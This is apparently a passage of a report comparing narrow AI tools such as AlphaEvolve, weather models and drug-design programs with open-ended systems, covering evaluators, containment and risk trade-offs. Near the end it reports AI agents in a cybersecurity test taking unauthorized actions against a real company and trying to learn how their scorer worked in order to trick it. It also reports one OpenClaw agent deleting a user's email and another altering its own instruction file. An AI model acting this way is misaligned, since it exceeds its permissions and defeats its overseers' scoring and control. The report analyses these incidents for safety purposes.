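| Fitting spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres | 592 |
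| Assigning jobs in data centers | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | The rule Google was using |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications in training Gemini | 23% faster on average | A rule designed by experts |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | The earlier version of the same model |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | Over 88% of cases solved | 14% before |

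Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some of its engineering results were modest. In a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, it removed unnecessary bits that other design software would have caught anyway. Google nevertheless now uses it regularly in chip design. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that it became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026.

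It is less clear how much of the success comes from the evolutionary search. In tests on two mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve performed clearly worse when it always started from the same program instead of building on earlier ones. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods can compete with such systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. If these findings hold, a good language model and a good evaluator may matter more than the details of the search loop that connects them.

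### Unforeseen candidates and a fixed objective

Like a narrow optimizer, each run of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve has a fixed objective, because people write the evaluator. But nobody foresaw the cap set or the scheduling rule they found, and AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can generate and score. Hughes and colleagues list FunSearch's mathematics among the achievements of open-ended systems. By their definition, though, FunSearch is probably only finitely open-ended on any one problem, because improvements stop once it finds the best possible answer.

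These systems partly support both sides. Like AlphaGo, they show that a system with a fixed objective can still make surprising discoveries, which weakens the argument for letting machines choose their own goals. They also show that a useful search may explore ideas no human specialist would have tried, which is hard to reconcile with the view that narrow tools only carry out steps people have planned. In a diagram of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues assign the "What?" to people and the "How?" to the system.

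This division has so far worked only where a computer can score the results. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments. FunSearch also works best when the score rewards partial progress, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. Neither system could have chosen the mechanism of Alzheimer's disease as a research problem.

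### Antibody fragments from the Virtual Lab

Biologists can separate search from use even when the final test happens in a laboratory. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a team of language-model agents that works with a human researcher. One agent acts as principal investigator and sets the agenda, others act as specialists such as an immunologist, and another looks for errors. The agents discuss plans in team meetings and carry out specific tasks in individual meetings.

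People chose the problem, which Stanford (2025) describes as finding a better way to create a vaccine against the virus that causes COVID-19. The project designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to attach to recent variants of the virus. The agents set up a procedure that started from four known nanobodies and used three narrow tools to look for helpful mutations. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, rated the mutations. A version of AlphaFold for protein complexes predicted how each nanobody would fit against the virus, and the program Rosetta refined the predictions. The procedure then selected 92 designs by a weighted score. The whole process took the agents a few days.

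*The Virtual Lab*, the study's preprint, reports that the human researcher gave high-level feedback along the way. An open review of the preprint on PREreview notes that the agents wrote 99% of the words, but people had to correct errors, including basic problems with files and software tools. The 99% figure therefore overstates the agents' independence, since a few words from a person can redirect a whole project. The review also criticizes the study for not comparing the agents with something simpler, such as a single chatbot.

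Scientists then made and tested the 92 nanobodies. Two of them, about 2%, looked especially promising against new strains, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that one gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other to JN.1. The remaining 90 took only some laboratory work to make and test. Binding in a laboratory does not show that a nanobody would protect a patient, so the two promising ones would still need years of testing.

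The agents supplied breadth, and the narrow tools made estimates that a language model could not make reliably alone. Each design was a fixed sequence of amino acids that scientists could test without trusting the agents, whatever had happened in their meetings.

### Three products to freeze

Testing a new medicine tells doctors about future patients only if those patients get the same medicine. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a certain severe reaction, the highest rate of that reaction still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

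3/*n*

If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that the rate of that side effect is below 1 in 1,000. If the molecule changed after the trial, they would have to start counting again. Companies therefore fix the molecule before the main trials, and regulators approve that molecule, however freely a search found it. But viruses change, and the original versions of the two successful nanobodies did not bind to the newer variants. The remedy is to search again and test the new product, which doesn't require a molecule that redesigns itself inside patients.

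A flight controller, which turns sensor readings into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, can also be frozen. It still reacts to its surroundings, for example by responding gently at high speed and strongly at low speed, but the rule for doing so stays the same. Engineers can then test the rule in a simulator before anyone flies with it.

Controllers that adjust themselves in flight are harder to test. NASA's X-15 rocket plane had a control system that changed its own sensitivity. In 1967, after the pilot Michael Adams came out of a spin, the system began to oscillate and kept its sensitivity too high. The plane broke up and Adams died. But a controller that adapts might save an aircraft with rare damage that nobody had planned for. Engineers can freeze the whole controller, but that gives up some of this protection. As a compromise, they can let the controller adapt within fixed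 limits, while a simple frozen program monitors it and takes over if the controller exceeds those limits.

Defense against an adaptive attacker is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a spam filter lets through 1 in 1,000 malicious messages. Someone who tries 3,000 independent variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it, and can then send that one to millions of people. The same failure rate would be reassuring in a medicine, but here the attacker looks for the failures and repeats them. Like FunSearch, an attacker who can test messages against the filter in private has a fixed evaluator and can make many attempts with little effort.

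Some frozen defenses survive such attacks. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's data, has kept the same design since the US government adopted it in 2001. Unlike filters and virus scanners, it doesn't rely on recognizing what attackers have done before. Developers of filters and scanners have to keep searching while the product is in use. They can still freeze and test each version, but longer tests leave users exposed to the newest attack for longer. Rushing is also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

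### What the evaluator has to measure

The middle position depends on the evaluator measuring what matters. If it doesn't, more searching may only find better ways to satisfy the wrong test. Even in mathematics, the evaluator needs careful design. AlphaEvolve used a numerical method to search for ways of multiplying matrices, and such methods can produce answers that are almost right. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round the numbers to the nearest whole or half number before checking them, so that only exact answers would count.

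Practical problems are harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring best guided AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Much of the human work had moved from finding solutions to writing the test that scores them.

The final test should also be separate from the one that guided the search. Suppose 1,000 scheduling rules are equally good, and the simulator's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the rule with the highest score will look about 0.3 points better than it is, a large error compared with a gain of 0.7%. When AlphaEvolve sped up some of the code that runs language models, the search checked each candidate on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed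 that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Google's result for power grids has not passed such a test in operation. Google says it demonstrated the potential to stabilize grids in simulations. A model that finds workable settings in 88% of cases still fails in about one in eight, so an operator would need to check every answer and have another method for the failures.

A fixed evaluator can also limit a search. In the programming experiment by Iacob and colleagues, the search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better programs, while the one that periodically replaced its evaluator kept improving. Developers can replace the evaluator during the search and still freeze the final program before testing it separately.

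### Whether the search can be contained

The other assumption is that the search phase can be contained. This is easiest when the search changes a marked part of a program and runs each candidate on an isolated computer. Containing a research agent that needs the internet and laboratory equipment is much harder. Testing its final product does not prevent harm that the agent causes during the search.

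The search also cannot be contained if its results can only be evaluated well in the high-stakes setting itself. For example, if a hospital searched for a better way to adjust drug doses in intensive care but had a poor simulator, the search would have to learn from real patients. It would then need the safeguards of a clinical trial, because freezing the final product would not protect the patients it had learned from.

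The products of a search can also change later searches. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication cut the training time of Gemini, the language model inside AlphaEvolve, by 1%. People reviewed and installed that improvement. If a system could install its own improvements, there would be no clear boundary between searching and using the result.

Where both assumptions hold, discovering a solution may require an open-ended search, but operating it often doesn't. A power company could give a research agent wide freedom to design a grid controller in simulation and still refuse to connect the agent to the grid. The company would have much less reason to stop searching for new defenses once the grid was running, because attackers would keep looking for weaknesses.

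## How the risks of the two kinds differ

The case for narrow tools partly assumes that they are much safer than open-ended systems. One clear advantage is that a program that only forecasts the weather cannot take up some other activity. But a narrow system can still fail on unfamiliar cases or score well without doing what people wanted. People can also trust it too much or use it to do harm.

### Weather outside the training data

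Heat waves are especially dangerous when they exceed anything a region has prepared for, and a forecasting model's training data then contains nothing like them for that region. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models that issue single forecasts. It used cases from 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind speed broke the local record for that month, based on data from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, many from the same events at neighboring locations.

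Most of the AI models had smaller errors than ECMWF's physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model did better on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as though their forecasts were capped near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early warning systems should not yet rely on such models alone.

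The ceiling may come partly from the training objective. Models that issue single forecasts often learn to minimize squared error, the objective that smoothed ECMWF's rain forecasts toward the average. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39 °C, but if we look only at the days when the record falls, it is always 3 degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared the models on cases where the forecast, not the observation, exceeded the record. The physics-based model still did better.

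Two studies from October 2026 tested AI ensembles instead of single forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 to 45% of the heat records in 2022 were above every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank for the most extreme records and at longer lead times. For single forecasts, changing only the dataset the researchers treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of models.

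Results for tropical cyclones have changed in a similar way. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and three newer AI ensembles. The two ensembles in operational use outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe.

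Unfamiliar inputs are a danger for narrow systems, but they do not always make them fail. Part of the problem was probably the objective, which people could replace once they had compared the forecasts with the actual weather and seen its faults. AlphaFold has made confident mistakes about altered proteins, and predictions of that kind are rarely checked so quickly.

### High scores for the wrong thing

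An objective can also fail on ordinary cases. Hospitals in the United States used a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. It predicted costs well, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The program could not choose its own goals, and more accurate cost predictions would not have corrected this error.

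People who check a narrow system's output may catch such errors, but its advice can influence them too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. The least experienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI's advice and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each figure comes from 30 readings, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

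*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray images, found a smaller effect. Readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, readers would gain about 11.6 points on average (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8). The advice would be well worth having, but it would weaken the human check when the AI was wrong, which is when the check is most needed. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points in those cases.

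Doctors may also lose skill from relying on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after its introduction, that rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomized and the mix of patients may have changed, so this is only early evidence that relying on AI reduced the doctors' skill. If it did, doctors at hospitals that use AI as an aid may be less able to work when the AI is unavailable.

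### Misuse of a narrow tool

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) showed how easily someone could misuse a drug-design program. The researchers inverted the part of the program's objective that normally penalized toxic molecules. Within hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The researchers made none of them, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the experiment did not show that these particular molecules are toxic.

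A fixed objective doesn't protect against misuse, because someone who controls the program can change the objective. Developers can train a general language model to refuse dangerous requests, though people sometimes get around the refusals. A program that only scores molecules has no information about why anyone wants them, so it can't refuse on that basis.

Biology has many such tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports on a review that rated 13 of 57 advanced tools as high concern for misuse and recommended individual assessments for another 15. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that rules written for chatbots may miss these tools. Some of those rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, and nobody knows how well computing power predicts the danger of a biological tool.

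Using these tools still takes expertise, which limits who can misuse them. General agents may weaken that limit. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says that agents can already do some of the initial work of choosing and running several such tools. The danger of a narrow tool therefore depends partly on which general systems its user has access to.

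### What open-endedness adds

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems bring risks of another kind, because an inspector cannot examine today what the system will produce next year. They define the risk of an artifact *A*, as an observer estimates it after seeing *t* artifacts, as

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ]

Here *h* is the harm that the artifact would do, and *M*ₜ is what the observer has learned so far. An artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold *ε*. An assessment fails over time if there are two later artifacts, *u* and then *v*, for which

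*R*ₜ(*A*ᵤ) ≤ *ε* but *R*ₜ(*A*ᵥ) > *ε*

Suppose an inspector has studied the first 10 designs from a system that invents batteries, and the limit on expected harm, *ε*, is 5 units. She expects 2 units of harm from design 20 and 9 from design 80. If she approves the whole system because design 20 looks safe, she will also wrongly approve design 80.

In this example the inspector could have avoided the mistake, because both estimates use what she knew after 10 designs. It would be more worrying if she also expected a harm of only 2 from design 80 and discovered the fire hazard after the battery was on sale. In symbols, *R*₁₀(*A*₈₀) ≤ *ε* but *R*₈₀(*A*₈₀) > *ε*. Sheth and colleagues seem to have this case in mind when they discuss artifacts that nobody can foresee, but their formula does not express it.

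The formula also applies to systems that are not open-ended. A frozen weather model, for example, might be safe this year and riskier in twenty years because the climate has warmed. Open-ended systems differ because they must meet the novelty condition, which guarantees that some later artifact will be harder to predict. A surprising artifact is not necessarily harmful, though. FunSearch's cap sets surprised mathematicians without endangering anyone. Whether novelty is dangerous depends on what the system can produce and what people do with it.

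Learnability, the other half of the definition, partly helps the inspector because her predictions improve with each design she studies. She can keep revising her assessment if she has time to examine each design before anyone uses it. If the company sells only design 20 and stops there, she does not have to predict design 80.

Sheth and colleagues have better support for two further concerns. An open-ended system has no fixed objective, so people have no stated goal to compare its behavior with. Failures are also hard to diagnose, because a small early difference can make a second run develop differently.

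Two reported examples involve OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one, the agent began deleting a user's email after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. It was still pursuing its assigned task, so the failure had more to do with memory than with open-endedness. In the other, an agent scheduled nightly additions to the file that held its own instructions, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. This is closer to the problem that Sheth and colleagues describe, because an inspection on the first day would not have covered the instructions added later.

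### Whether a fixed reward makes behavior predictable

According to Sheth and colleagues, a fixed reward helps people predict what a trained system will do, because the system is more likely to act in ways that score highly than in ways that score poorly. For example, nobody expects a strong chess program to give away its queen for nothing. But the reward only partly predicts behavior, because many different actions can earn a high score. Experts knew that AlphaGo would play to win, but its moves still surprised them.

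A delivery robot might get 100 points for the fastest route and 97 for a slightly slower one. If the fastest route crosses a playground, an engineer who knows the reward and the routes can predict that the robot will take it, and can add a penalty before anyone gets hurt. An engineer who doesn't know about the playground would predict a fast delivery but miss the danger. A fixed reward therefore helps most when people can also work out which actions will score well. Engineers could examine the whole table of advice in ACAS X, but nobody can list everything a general agent might do to complete a task on the internet.

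### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also claim that when developers of open-ended systems improve any two of safety, speed and novelty, the third necessarily gets worse. They illustrate the claim with a triangle and offer one example, but do not show that it follows from their definitions.

Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. This is a plausible case of growth outpacing safety work. However, user numbers do not measure how fast a system produces artifacts or how original they are, and there is no slower-growing registry for comparison.

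The claim that speed, novelty and safety conflict holds under the narrower assumption that the amount of review is fixed. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week, and a familiar design takes one hour to check while a highly original one takes four. They can check 40 familiar designs or 10 original ones. If the system produces 40 original designs a week, 30 will go unchecked unless people slow it down.

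A company can ease the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety by hiring more reviewers or building a better test. A proof checker, for example, lets mathematicians accept more proofs, including stranger ones, without accepting more false ones. A badly designed system might also improve in all three respects at once. Some trade-off probably remains after developers have made the easy improvements, but that doesn't show that every gain in speed and novelty reduces safety. Sheth and colleagues recommend slower and more closely supervised exploration where failures could be severe or irreversible, and their advice doesn't depend on every such gain reducing safety.

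### Assigned tasks and unauthorized actions

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI took unauthorized actions against a real company, Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the AI evaluation group METR. An automatic scorer graded the agents' assigned tasks, and Greenblatt writes that the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

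This motive looks more like a familiar failure of fixed objectives than like free exploration. Nobody had asked the agents to choose their own problems, and they acted partly to raise a score. But they did choose their own subgoals, so they had far more self-direction than AlphaFold has.

Generality and access were both necessary. A program that could only predict protein structures could not have done this, whatever its objective. Equally capable agents could not have done it either without access to the company's systems. It is much less clear that open-endedness was necessary, at least in the sense of a system that sets its own goals or never stops producing novelty.

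The investigation did not settle which cause mattered most, because it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior. Even so, the incident is strong evidence that a fixed objective does not make a general agent safe. It also gives some support to Sheth and colleagues' broader worry about unpredictability, since developers who let an agent choose its methods have to guard against methods they have not thought of.

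### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose that a company must choose between two systems. The narrow one would yield 70 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The open-ended one would yield 100 units and has a 2% chance. If a disaster costs *D* units and the company receives the benefit either way, the expected values are

narrow: 70 − 0.01*D*

open-ended: 100 − 0.02*D*

The two systems have the same expected value when 0.01*D* = 30, or *D* = 3,000. The open-ended system is better if the loss from a disaster is smaller than that, and the narrow one is better if it is larger. For example, with a loss of 1,000 units, the expected values are 60 for the narrow system and 80 for the open-ended one. With a loss of 10,000 units, they are −30 and −100, so the company would do better to use neither.

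Suppose the company trusts the 1% estimate but not the 2% estimate. The open-ended system is then better only if its probability of disaster is below 0.01 + 30/*D*.

| Cost of a disaster | The open-ended system is better if its chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.03% |

A company considering an open-ended system may need only a rough estimate of its safety if the possible disaster is modest, but for a very severe one it would have to know that the system was almost exactly as safe as the narrow alternative.

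Uncertainty about the probability of a disaster does not by itself favor the narrow system. If the company can say how likely each possible value is, only the average matters. It might think there is a 90% chance that the probability is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is then 3.8%, and the narrow system becomes better once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 1,070 units. If the less likely value were 1% instead of 20%, the average would be 1.9%, and the threshold would rise to about 3,330 units.

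The company may know even less, for example only that the probability is between 0.5% and 10%. At 0.5%, the open-ended system is better whatever a disaster costs. At 10%, the narrow system is better once a disaster costs more than 333 units. Above that cost, the company can't choose by expected value alone and needs some other rule.

One rule is to prepare for the worst case, which favors the narrow system whenever a disaster would cause a loss of more than 333 units. Another is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse the company's choice turns out than the alternative. If a disaster causes a loss of 3,000 units, the largest regret from choosing the open-ended system is 240 units, because at 10% it is worth −200 and the narrow system is worth 40. The largest regret from choosing the narrow system is only 45 units, because at 0.5% the open-ended system is worth 85.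 The regret rule favors the narrow system when the loss is above about 700 units. Both rules therefore favor the narrow system at much smaller losses than the original threshold of 3,000, but they depend on the upper limit of 10%, which may be a guess.

Testing can narrow the range, but, as with medicines, the count of safe uses starts again whenever the system changes. By the 3/*n* rule, 150 independent uses of an unchanged system without a disaster would support a rate below 2%. A system that keeps changing may never build such a record, which is the most convincing reason to treat it differently from a frozen one. The narrow system's 1% is also uncertain, especially if it leaves out misuse, because a trial with honest users cannot measure how often someone will try to do harm.

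The company may be able to reduce the damage from a disaster instead of estimating its probability more precisely. Suppose the company would lose 3,000 units in a disaster with the narrow system, but keeping the open-ended system in a simulator would limit its worst loss to 500. Even with a 10% chance of that loss, the open-ended system would be worth 50 units and the narrow one only 40. The calculation holds only if the simulator contains the system, and the agents in the OpenAI test did not stay within the limits of their simulator.
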